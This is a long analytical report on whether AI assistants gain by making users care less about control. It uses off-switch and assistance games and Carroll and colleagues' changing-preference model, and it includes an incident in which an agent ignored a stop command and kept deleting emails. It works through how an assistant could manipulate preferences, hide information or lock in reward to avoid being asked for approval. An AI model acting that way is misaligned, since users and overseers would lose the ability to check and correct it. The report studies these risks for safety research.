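# The incentive for AI assistants to make people care less about control

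## Control as something people want, and how an assistant could change that

AI assistants now send messages, buy things and delete files for the people who use them. Control here means a person's power to decide, check, correct or stop what an assistant does. An assistant built to satisfy its user's preferences can respect the wish for control, but it can also act in ways that weaken that wish, which leaves less of it to satisfy. AI safety researchers have studied this second possibility mostly in theory, and mostly for preferences in general. No one has directly measured an assistant making someone care less about control, so the case rests on theory and on experiments with related effects.

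An everyday example is asking an assistant to tidy an inbox, but to propose deletions and wait for approval. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave roughly that instruction to the open-source agent OpenClaw on 23 February 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, the rule about waiting apparently dropped out of the model's working memory, and the agent started deleting. Yue told it to stop, but it continued. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

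Most people would mind this, but they could have different reasons. Suppose the agent had deleted only messages that Yue would have deleted anyway. A person who wants control because it leads to better results (its instrumental value) would have little to object to except the risk. A person who wants control for its own sake (its intrinsic value) would still object, because the agent took a decision that was theirs. In this report, *w* stands for this second kind of value, meaning how much a person minds when the assistant goes ahead without asking, or likes it when the assistant asks, apart from the quality of the result. Economists measure something similar called the "control premium", which is how much money people give up to keep a decision in their own hands.

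The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes both kinds of value in *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines a user, Harriet, whose robot Robbie has learned her preferences completely. Harriet doesn't care whether Robbie defers to her, since he will do what she would have done, so control matters to her only as a means. Near the end of the book, though, Russell counts autonomy among the things people prefer in how they conduct their lives, and expects that well-designed machines may insist on leaving some decisions to humans even when the humans would rather not bother. An assistant that took both passages seriously would have to find out whether its user values control only as a means or also for its own sake.

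### The assistance game and the off-switch game

The usual formal model of such an assistant is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it under the name in the paper's title. In the game, a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as it observes the human. The reward at each step depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which stands for whatever determines how the human judges outcomes.

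One of their examples concerns office supplies. θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the human prefers paperclips to staples. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Ninety of the favourite is better than fifty of each only if the preference is strong enough. So a human who is nearly indifferent, with θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, does best to make one paperclip and one staple as a signal, and the robot responds with 50 of each. Nobody has to program this convention, because it follows from both players having the same goal and only the human knowing what it is.

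*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Say the robot's best estimate is that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
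- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a person who knows which case it is will allow the good action and stop the bad one.

Waiting beats acting by 4, the expected loss that the person's veto prevents, and beats switching off by 6, the expected gain that the person's permission allows. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this incentive is never negative when the person is rational and informed. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good for the person and to it being bad. Russell applies the same logic to an assistant that could book Harriet an expensive hotel, where the booking's value to her could be anywhere from −40 to +60. Booking is worth 10 on average and waiting is worth 18.

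The result depends heavily on how reliable the person's judgment is. If she makes the wrong call one time in ten, whether the robot's action would be good or bad, the value of waiting in the first example falls from 6 to 5. If she is wrong four times in ten, it falls to 2, and the robot gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car carrying a toddler, where giving the child the off switch would be irresponsible. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning, or might doubt that it will learn people's actual preferences.

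Even with a perfectly rational user, an assistant can sometimes do better by acting without asking if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants some files deleted. Her computer is equally likely to run an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code is equally likely to suit only the old system or only the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Code that fits earns 3 on the old system and 5 on the new. New code crashes the old system (−5), while old code fails harmlessly on the new one (−1). If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair averages 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75, which is the best they can do.

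### Adding the value placed on control

All of these games assume that an action has the same payoff whether or not the person allowed it, which means *w* is zero. Garber and colleagues list this among their simplifications and point out that, as a result, the person's feedback carries no penalty. Under the same assumption, acting without her permission carries no penalty either.

Since *w* is one more preference, we can include it by subtracting it whenever the assistant acts without asking. In the +10/−10 example, acting is now worth 2 − *w*, but waiting was already better, so the best choice doesn't change. In the file-deletion example, the original best plan skips the question half the time, so it is now worth 1.75 − *w*/2. Once *w* is above 1, the assistant does better to abandon old code and ask about new code, which averages 1.25. A user who minds enough gives up half a point of results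 to avoid an assistant that acts without asking, and an assistant that served her preferences would go along with that.

*w* also changes what the assistant should do when it has nothing left to learn. Russell suggests adding a cost, *c*, for interrupting Harriet, since her time is valuable. If the assistant is certain that an action is worth 10, she gets 10 − *w* if it acts and 10 − *c* if it asks, so it should keep asking for as long as *w* is larger than *c*. A Harriet who stops caring about deference once Robbie is surely right has a *w* of zero. If her *w* were larger than *c*, she would want him to ask forever, and he would know that.

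This is good news for control, but the person's preferences stay fixed throughout the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as a "static" parameter, drawn once at the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise starts from an objective that the human already knows and the robot has to work out. An assistant in such a game can learn *w* but cannot change it.

Real people's preferences are less fixed. For a user with *w* = 3 and *c* = 1, the assistant does best by asking, which gives a value of 9. If a few months of using the assistant lowered her *w* to 0, it could act without asking, for a value of 10. Judged by her new preferences, she would be better served. Whether the assistant has reason to cause this depends on whether its objective counts her preferences from before the change or after it, and on how much value is lost while the change happens.

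### Four changes that look alike

Imagine a user who once insisted on approving every action and now waves everything through. At least four different things could have happened.

- She has learned that the assistant is reliable. She used to think its actions were good 60% of the time, she now thinks 98%, and she is right. Her *w* is where it was. Checking simply buys her less: with the payoffs above, her veto now prevents an expected loss of 0.2 instead of 4.
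- Something has misled her about its reliability. She believes 98% and the truth is still 60%.
- She has come to care less about deciding. Her beliefs about the assistant are the same as before, and her *w* has dropped.
- She has lost the means to decide. The stop command doesn't work from her phone, or she no longer understands the work well enough to judge it. She may mind this as much as ever.

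This report is about people caring less. The other three matter because people confuse them with caring less, and because records of behaviour rarely separate them. *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026), written by two engineers on that coding assistant, gives a week of internal usage data for its command-line version. Users approved 97.1% of requests for permission, and 13.4% of sessions started with approvals turned off. Every item on the list above could produce numbers like these. So could fatigue, which the users quoted there complain about, and which affects *c* rather than *w*. To isolate *w*, a researcher would have to hold constant both the results and the person's beliefs about them, then see whether she still wanted the say.

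What counts as "caring less" is also somewhat unclear. Russell distinguishes preference change from preference update, in which a person who was unsure of her own preferences learns more about them through experience. Someone who delegates for a month and finds that she never much minded doing so has updated her preferences, while someone whose assistant wore down her objection has had her preferences changed. The two cases could seem much the same to an observer, and perhaps to the person herself.

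*w* can also fall while everything else about control remains intact. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets out a demanding standard for an assistant that people can shut down. The assistant must obey shutdown requests, and shutting it down must never leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline. It must also leave her vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the system continue is worse than stopping it. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, an assistant that meets this standard can still influence her mood and preferences, provided it also does enough good to make letting it continue worthwhile.

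### Early statements of the worry

The first formal treatments were about programmers, not users. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it and, among other things, does not try to manipulate or deceive them. They thought most objectives would give a system reason to resist correction. A system with the wrong objective scores better by that objective if nobody changes it, so it has a reason to convince its programmers that nothing needs fixing. In their model of a shutdown button, a system that gets too little reward for shutting down will give up some reward to make a press of the button less likely, and one that gets too much will try to get the button pressed.

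This is mostly manipulation of beliefs, the "misled" case. One of their examples is closer to changing the person. A system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but uncertain about what produces it, would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of that paper, argues in *User manipulation* that if a system's goal involves any steps that go through users, then by default it has an instrumental reason to "optimize" the users too. He adds that even a system that faithfully follows instructions will predict more success in futures where the instructions are easier. This incentive extends beyond deception, since one way to get easier instructions is to have a user who wants easier things.

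Russell made the step to preferences explicit. His main example is the algorithm that picks what people see on social media. He argues that if its objective is clicks, the solution is to change users' preferences so that their clicks become more predictable. His evidence for this is thin. The book describes a mechanism and some alarming consequences but gives no measurements, and his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* supports the same claim with a *Wired* article that he co-wrote. But the general argument doesn't depend on social media, because any machine that is rewarded for satisfying preferences can do better if those preferences are easier to satisfy. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts this as an unsolved problem for assistance games and compares it with the way propaganda shapes people to fit existing power structures. He doesn't think a ban on influencing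 preferences could work, because any useful robot will affect what its owner wants.

The wish for control seems more likely than most preferences to be at risk, though none of these passages singles it out. A wish to have the final say can come up in almost every task an assistant does, whereas a dislike of durian makes its job harder only when it shops for fruit.

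## Theory: when lowering the value placed on control pays

To find out whether an assistant gains by changing its user's preferences, we need a model in which it can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides one, called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). None of the paper's examples is about control, but the model also covers *w*, and a few numbers are enough to work out when an assistant gains by lowering it. The answer depends on how far ahead the assistant plans and, less obviously, on a choice about scoring that can't be settled from any record of the user's decisions.

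### A model in which preferences move

An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a machine making a series of decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the machine picks an action, the world moves to a new state (perhaps partly by chance) and the machine collects a reward. A DR-MDP adds a person whose judgments can change. It has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world.
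- Θ, the possible preference states of the person. Each θ works as it does in the assistance game, except that it can now change, and it includes her beliefs and moods.
- *A*, the actions open to the assistant.
- *T*, the transition rule. Given the current state, the current θ and the assistant's action, it gives the probability of each next state and each next θ. Influence enters the model here.
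- *R*θ, a family of reward functions, one for each θ. The same action in the same state can be worth 10 to her in one preference state and −100 in another.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant already knows all of this, including how its actions change people. This assumption is unrealistic, but they point out that it strengthens their conclusions, because the difficulties they find remain even when the assistant has nothing left to learn.

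Since θ includes beliefs, the model alone doesn't distinguish learning that an assistant is reliable from caring less about having the final say. In the control examples below, only *w* changes.

The five parts also leave open which θ to use when evaluating outcomes. One option is real-time reward, which adds up *R*θ over time, using the θ that the person has at each step, so it evaluates Friday's outcomes by Friday's preferences. This sounds fair, and Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems based on reinforcement learning already maximise something close to it, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. An assistant that collected a satisfaction rating every day and maximised the total would be similar. If we instead treat θ as part of the world's state, with a single reward function that depends on it, the most natural reading is still real-time reward,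 even though nobody has consciously chosen it.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an assistant that does nothing at every step, under which people's preferences still drift. A policy influences a person if it leads to a different probability distribution over the sequence of her preference states than the inactive assistant does. An objective creates an influence incentive if *every* policy that is best under it influences her, so there is no incentive if even one of the best policies does not. Influence counts even if it is a side effect that the assistant isn't aiming at. Because the definition is about best policies, an influence incentive doesn't show that any trained assistant has found such a policy, or that real people would respond as assumed in the model.

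Their main example has a user called Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he goes back to his natural state.

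Over two steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories earns a total reward of −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90. So for any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy under real-time reward is to convert Bob and keep him converted. At the start, Bob wanted the system never to do this, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist.

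Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the numbers are right, we can conclude that Bob is better off only by assuming that we can add up satisfaction across time and that a point of satisfaction means the same for him before and after the change. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The second matters a great deal for control.

### To ask or to act

The following version is about control. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from Carroll and colleagues. Each day an assistant does one job worth 10 to its user. If it asks her first, the value drops to 7 because asking takes some of her time. If it acts alone, the value is 10 − *w*, where *w* is how much she minds not being asked. Her *w* is 5, so acting alone would be worth only 5. The assistant therefore asks and gets 7 a day.

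Now suppose the assistant can persuade her to care less about control. It spends a while telling her that successful people don't fuss over small decisions. This wastes her time and irritates her, a one-off loss of 6, but her *w* drops to 1 and stays there. Her beliefs about the assistant's reliability don't change. Acting alone is now worth 9 a day.

- Over three days, influencing her yields 3 × 9 − 6 = 21, the same as asking every day.
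- Over four days, it yields 30 against 28.
- Over ten days, it yields 84 against 70.

If an inactive assistant would have left her *w* at 5, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every horizon of four days or more. At three days the plans tie, and one of them does not influence her, so there is no incentive by the definition above.

Neither version of the user would choose the plan with the influence. If the user with *w* = 5 judges all ten days, that plan is worth 10 × 5 − 6 = 44, less than the 70 she gets from being asked. If the user with *w* = 1 judges all ten, it is worth 84, less than the 90 she would get if the assistant skipped the lecture and acted alone from the first day. The plan wins under real-time reward because the influence changes which version of the user does the judging. Objectives that fix the judge in advance give different answers, but they also have problems.

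The size of the change matters too. In this example, asking takes 3 off the assistant's daily score. If the assistant lowers *w* from 5 to 4, it still does better by asking and still scores 7, so it gains nothing. It gains only once *w* is below 3. If a user's *w* starts at 2, the assistant already acts without asking her and scores 8 a day, and each unit it takes off her *w* adds one to that score. So even slight influence raises the assistant's score with people who mind a little, but not enough to make asking worthwhile.

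### The same user with a different score

So far *w* has been a loss the user suffers when the assistant acts without asking. It could equally be a pleasure she gets when the assistant asks. Asking is then worth 7 + *w*, and acting alone is worth 10 whatever her *w* is. Asking is better at *w* = 5 (12 against 10), while acting alone is better at *w* = 1 (10 against 8). Asking is still worth *w* − 3 more than acting alone, so the best choice for a given *w* is the same under both scorings.

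But the incentive has reversed. Lowering her *w* from 5 to 1 now cuts the daily score from 12 to 10, while raising it to 9 lifts the score to 16. If raising it also deducts 6 points once, the total is still higher from the second day than if *w* had stayed at 5, and after ten days it is 154 rather than 120.

Mixtures are possible as well. Let *q* be the value of asking and *v* the value of acting alone, both apart from *w*, and let *b* be the share of *w* that she experiences as pleasure at being asked, with the rest being annoyance at being bypassed. Then:

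- asking = *q* + *bw*
- acting alone = *v* − (1 − *b*)*w*

If her *w* falls from *w*₀ to *w*₁, and the assistant switches from asking to acting alone, the daily gain is

(*v* − *q* − *w*₁) − *b*(*w*₀ − *w*₁).

The first bracket is what the assistant saves by not asking, minus her remaining objection. The second term is the pleasure she has lost in being asked. In the example this comes to 2 − 4*b*.

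| *b* | Asking, *w* = 5 | Acting alone, *w* = 1 | Daily gain from lowering *w* to 1 | Daily gain from raising *w* to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | +2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 8.25 | 9.25 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | −2 | +4 |

If lowering and raising *w* take equal effort, lowering it is the better plan when *b* is less than a quarter, and raising it is better when *b* is more. An assistant that makes its user like being consulted may still harm her, since she spends more and more of her life answering questions, but she keeps her say in decisions.

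If the assistant already bypasses a user and would continue to do so, the gain from lowering *w* is (1 − *b*)(*w*₀ − *w*₁), which is never negative. So *b* can reverse the incentive to lower *w* only for users the assistant currently asks.

### Why choices cannot reveal *b*

Asking is worth *q* + *bw*, and acting alone is worth (*v* − *w*) + *bw*. At any fixed *w*, a larger *b* raises both values by the same amount, so it doesn't change anyone's choice. We therefore can't learn anything about *b* by watching a user with settled preferences, even for years.

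This is a simple case of a well-known problem in reward learning, where a machine infers what people want from what they do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that many reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even with infinite data.

Noisy choices don't help an observer much. Suppose the user is more likely to pick the better option when its advantage is larger. An observer who knows *q*, *v* and how noisy she is can then estimate *w* from how often she picks each option. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two reward functions produce the same noisy behaviour exactly when they differ only by two kinds of change, so the observer cannot detect either kind. One moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without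 altering the average reward. The other, called potential shaping, attaches a number to each state, then adds to each step the discounted number of the state it leads to and subtracts the number of the state it leaves. If every state has the same number, potential shaping adds a constant bonus to every step, which is what *b* adds when *w* is fixed.

As Skalse and colleagues point out, such ambiguity is harmless when all the candidate reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use. If the assistant can't affect *w*, the ambiguity in *b* is harmless, because the assistant should ask whenever *w* is above 3 and act otherwise, whatever *b* is. Once the assistant can change *w*, different values of *b* can lead to different results. An engineer who tested a learned reward function only on users with stable preferences would find nothing wrong with it, but it could still give the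 assistant an incentive to push *w* down or up.

Economists who estimate payoffs from choices have the same problem. They usually get around it by fixing the payoff of one action in advance and estimating the others relative to it, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. In the example, fixing the value of asking at 7 for every *w* amounts to setting *b* = 0, and fixing the value of acting alone at 10 amounts to setting *b* = 1. When an assistant can influence people, this seemingly technical choice determines the direction of the influence.

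A company could also make this decision without noticing, through how it collects feedback. If it counts only complaints, *b* = 0, because users don't complain when the assistant asks, and they complain more when it acts alone the higher *w* is. If it counts only thanks, *b* = 1.

The problem extends beyond control. In another of their examples, Carroll and colleagues give a person two preference states. In the original state, being left alone is worth 5 and being influenced is worth 0. In the influenced state, the values are 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone by 5 in both states. Yet maximising real-time reward means influencing them at every step except the last. Over three steps, this earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for leaving them alone. If we subtract 20 from both values in the influenced state, the person's choices stay the same but the incentive disappears. Carroll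 and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt real-time reward, and it does seem strange to influence someone to raise a number that none of their choices could confirm.

It might also help to ask the user whether she would like to care less about being consulted, but her answer would probably mix *b* with her view of what sort of person she wants to be. A DR-MDP does not explicitly represent such a view, because its reward functions score actions and outcomes, not changes from one preference state to another. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls these views "meta-preferences" and uses them to limit which policies an assistant may follow, which avoids having to quantify them.

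### How far ahead the assistant plans

In the ask-or-act example with *b* = 0, influence pays once the assistant looks four days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, their Theorem 1. It applies to a finite DR-MDP that meets these conditions:

- The person has exactly two possible preference states, the original one and an influenced one.
- Nothing happens by chance.
- The person moves to the influenced state only if the assistant takes a particular action, in a state of the world that it can reach.
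- The person can never move back.

If the assistant can get a higher long-run average real-time reward per step once the person is in the influenced state than it could by never influencing them, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive when the horizon is long enough.

The proof constructs a policy that beats every policy without influence. The assistant takes the shortest route to the influencing action and then follows the policy with the higher average. The loss along the way is finite, so its effect on the average shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. The constructed policy's lead over any policy without influence eventually grows in proportion to the horizon. Only finitely many such policies need to be considered, so some horizon is long enough for it to beat them all.

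With *b* = 0, the ask-or-act example satisfies the conditions because the average is 7 without influence and 9 after it. The theorem would still apply if persuading her reduced the total by 600 instead of 6, but the influence would then raise the total only from the 301st day, so "sufficiently long" can be longer than anyone keeps an assistant. With *b* = 1, the average falls from 12 to 10, so the theorem doesn't imply an incentive to lower *w*. If we change the influenced state to *w* = 9, the theorem applies again and implies an incentive to raise *w*.

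The condition that she can never move back is important. Suppose her *w* returned to 5 after some number of days, and the assistant had to repeat the lecture each time. It would lose 6 with each lecture, then gain 2 a day until the effect wore off. If the effect wore off within three days, influencing her would never produce a net gain, no matter how far ahead the assistant planned. So how long such changes last in real people matters as much as whether they happen.

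The theorem's conditions are sufficient for the incentive to exist, but not necessary. Bob returns to his natural state whenever the system leaves him alone, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him. The incentive still exists in his case because the system loses nothing extra by keeping him converted. The influence also doesn't have to be certain to work. If a single attempt to persuade the user had a 50% chance of success, the expected gain would be 1 a day, and the attempt would produce a net expected gain from the seventh day.

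Researchers had disagreed about how far ahead assistants should plan. Some recommended short horizons, as all this might suggest, and others recommended long ones. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects that a longer horizon can have.

Longer training episodes can make new kinds of influence possible, because a system can't learn a strategy that takes more steps than its training episodes cover. If it took two weeks of remarks to get *w* below 3, an assistant trained on one-week episodes could never complete that strategy during training.

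It can also give influence time to make up for the loss it causes at first, as happens with Bob at three steps and with the ask-or-act user at four days.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can lead a system to take delayed harm into account. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender that can offer a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait scores better at first but leaves the user disillusioned, after which everything the system recommends is worth less to them. A recommender that looks one step ahead gives clickbait to any user who still trusts it. One that plans further ahead recommends news until the last step, when there are no later recommendations to affect. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

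The effects can combine. In one case constructed by Carroll and colleagues, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step and possible but not worthwhile with two to five. It is the best policy with six to fifteen steps, but not with sixteen or more, because the reward from the influenced person shrinks by one at each step. A system can also have several kinds of influence available at once, each depending on the horizon in its own way. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait and thereby make it worthwhile for the system to addict people.

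A short horizon doesn't prevent accidental influence either. Suppose that on some days the ask-or-act assistant's job is urgent, so that acting alone is worth 20 − *w* while asking is still worth 7, and that the user's *w* falls by half a point each time she is bypassed, because she gets used to it. An assistant that considers only the current day will act alone on the first urgent day, when acting is worth 15. After five urgent days her *w* is 2.5, and the assistant stops asking on ordinary days as well. Lowering *w* adds nothing to the current day's payoff, but this still counts as an influence incentive because every policy that is best for the current day lowers *w*.

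It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Some recommenders choose one item at a time, picking whichever they predict will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system, collects data and retrains it, then under idealised assumptions it converges on the policy that a long-horizon planner would have chosen. The assumptions include accurate predictions, which real systems may not achieve. But an assistant trained to choose each reply to maximise the chance that the user renews a subscription might effectively plan further ahead than it appears to.

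### When the assistant is still learning

These calculations assume that the assistant knows what its user wants. In an assistance game, it has to learn this from her, which gives her some protection, though that protection may not last.

Suppose that in the off-switch example, with payoffs of +10 and −10, asking reduces the payoff by 3. While the assistant is only 60% sure that the action is good, asking is worth 3 and beats acting alone whatever her *w* is, so the assistant gains nothing by lowering it. Once the assistant is 98% sure, asking is worth 6.8 and acting alone is worth 9.6 − *w*. With *b* = 0, lowering *w* from 5 to 1 then gains the assistant 1.8 a day. The value of her answer had protected her, but that value shrinks as the assistant gets better at its job.

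*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022), a post on the Alignment Forum, states the general principle that an agent will try to manipulate someone's action if influencing it is worth more to the agent than observing what the person would have done otherwise. In Ward's example, two people each have an assistant that is learning which of two vaccines its user prefers. One assistant can poison the other person so that they give no feedback, which changes what the other assistant learns and does. Ward proposes giving the assistants a prior assumption that all people want similar things. The other person's choices then carry information about the assistant's own user, which the assistant would lose by silencing them.

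Commenting on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked whether this was a temporary solution at best, since an agent that has learned all it can will start manipulating. Ward had acknowledged the problem and suggested keeping agents uncertain for longer, perhaps by modelling preferences as changing over time. Shah's objection seems right, and it also applies to an assistant with a single user. Ward's example doesn't itself show an incentive to lower *w*, because poisoning someone takes away their control without making them value it less. But the comparison between influencing and observing applies both to taking away control and to lowering the value placed on it.

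A learner can also gain by choosing how it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, imagine a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so lowers its reward by 1 under both reward functions, since 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's choices can shift, on average, the reward function it ends up with. In their simulations, such an agent also sometimes avoids learning. When both parents would say "doctor", it pursues the banker's reward without asking either of them.

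An assistant could do something similar with *w* if it asked its user only once how much she wants to be consulted and treated her answer as final. On a quiet morning she would answer as if her *w* were 5, and at the end of a long day as if it were 1. By waiting until the evening to ask, the assistant could score itself at 9 a day instead of 7, because it would change what it counts as her preference without changing how much she minds.

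A properly specified assistance game doesn't reward the assistant for lowering the value people place on control. If the assistant can't affect θ and updates its beliefs about θ by the rules of probability, then no policy it chooses can shift its expected conclusion about θ in its favor. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process "uninfluenceable" and prove that it can't be rigged.

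However, a fixed θ can describe a person who changes. Under one possible θ, she minds being bypassed at a level of 5 until somebody talks her out of it, and at a level of 1 from then on. Carroll and colleagues prove that any DR-MDP objective of the sort they consider, including real-time reward, can be rewritten as a single unchanging reward function if that function can depend on everything that has happened so far. An assistant that believed its user had the θ described above would persuade her to mind less, for the same reasons as in the ask-or-act example, and it would count this as satisfying preferences she had all along. Keeping θ fixed removes the incentive only if the assistant gives no weight to reward functions of this kind.

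Mistakes by the user, or by the assistant about the user, create further incentives to interfere. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant can have reason to interfere with what a person observes if that person chooses noisily. This affects her control, since she can't check what she can't see, but it doesn't change *w*. Carey and Everitt describe an operator who wants one of three options and whose answer moves one place along the list if the agent manipulates them. An agent that knows about the shift can correct for it, so manipulating the operator doesn't make it less accurate. But if the operator is immune to manipulation, the same correction leads the agent to the wrong option. Whether the agent manipulates depends on how likely it thinks each kind of operator is.

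Manipulation also makes it harder for others to find out what the person wanted. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make someone behave in any way it likes, and its choice of behaviour doesn't depend on what they want, then their behaviour carries no information about their preferences. Few manipulators have that much power, so in practice less information would be lost. But an observer who can't rule out manipulation has the same difficulty, even if none took place. If a user has stopped objecting after months with an assistant that could have talked her out of objecting, her silence is weak evidence that she never minded.

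## Theory: whose preferences should count after they change

Under real-time reward, the ask-or-act assistant gains by persuading its user not to mind when it acts without asking, because the persuaded user then judges the later days. One remedy is to have another version of her judge them instead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time reward, and conclude that each either rewards influence people might well object to or makes the system too cautious to be much use. They don't discuss control, but applying their objectives to the ask-or-act user is easy and gives conflicting results about whether the assistant should ask her at all.

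Let *r*(*t*, θ) be the value of what happens at step *t*, as judged by preference state θ. The user starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step *t* and ends in state θₕ. P₀ is the probability of an event if the assistant does nothing. The table uses the first scoring of the ask-or-act example. Asking scores 7 a day and acting alone scores 10 − *w*. Persuasion subtracts 6 once and lowers *w* from 5 to 1.

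| Objective | What the assistant maximises (in expectation) | Best ten-day plan if *w* starts at 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ *r*(*t*, θₜ) | Persuade her at once, then act alone | 84 |
| Final | Σ *r*(*t*, θₕ) | Act alone throughout, persuade her on any day | 84 |
| Initial | Σ *r*(*t*, θ₀) | Ask | 70 |
| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σθ P₀(θₜ = θ) · *r*(*t*, θ) | Ask | 70 |
| Constrained real-time | Σ *r*(*t*, θₜ), using only policies with P(θ₀, …, θₕ) = P₀(θ₀, …, θₕ) | Ask | 70 |
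| Myopic | *r*(*t*, θₜ) for the current step only | Ask | 7 a day |
| Privileged | Σ *r*(*t*, θᵖ), for one chosen state θᵖ | Ask if θᵖ has *w* = 5, act alone if it has *w* = 1 | 70 or 90 |
| ParetoUD | No single sum (explained below) | Depends on the baseline | – |

### Judging by the end

Final reward judges all ten days by the preferences she ends up with. The case for it is that people often understand a decision better afterwards. But it gives the assistant even more freedom than real-time reward does. The assistant can act alone for nine days while her *w* is still 5, persuade her on the tenth, and still score 84, because final reward applies her last-day *w* of 1 to all ten days. Judged by the preferences she had on each day, the same ten days score only 48.

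Short-lived influence also becomes worthwhile, because her *w* only has to be low when she gives her verdict. If the assistant could choose the timing, an effect that lasted an hour would be enough.

Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots, in which raters compare finished responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The resemblance is loose, because it assumes that reading a response can change the rater's preferences. Raters also often judge responses written for someone else, in which case the direct incentive is to influence the rater rather than the user. If a rater came to find permission requests fussy, their ratings would train the model to make fewer of them, possibly for all users.

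### Judging by the start

Initial reward looks like the natural safeguard, because the assistant can't change what she wanted at the start. Asking every day is the best plan when judged by *w* = 5, so the assistant asks.

If a user's *w* starts at 1, the assistant acts alone and expects to score 90. On the morning of the fourth day, she reads about an agent that emptied somebody's inbox, and her *w* rises to 5. Acting alone is now worth 5 a day to her and asking is worth 7, but acting alone still scores 9 a day under the objective. If she turned on approvals for the remaining seven days, the score would fall by 14. The assistant therefore gains from any way of preventing this that lowers the score by less than 14, such as hiding the story from her or soothing her until her *w* is back at 1.

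Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". In their conspiracy example, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, initial reward favours keeping him one. If he recovered, the system would convert him again, against his current wishes. They also describe a cooking game in which a player starts out caring only about delivering plates, but comes to like handling onions by doing it. A robot that judges outcomes by the player's initial tastes would stop him from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when that would help the team. Relearning people's preferences at regular intervals may not fix this, because a user whom the assistant has kept at *w* = 1 will report *w* = 1 every time.

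Initial reward can also favour changing people. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will be averse to it. By his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then value each step at −10. An assistant that maximised real-time reward would leave him alone.

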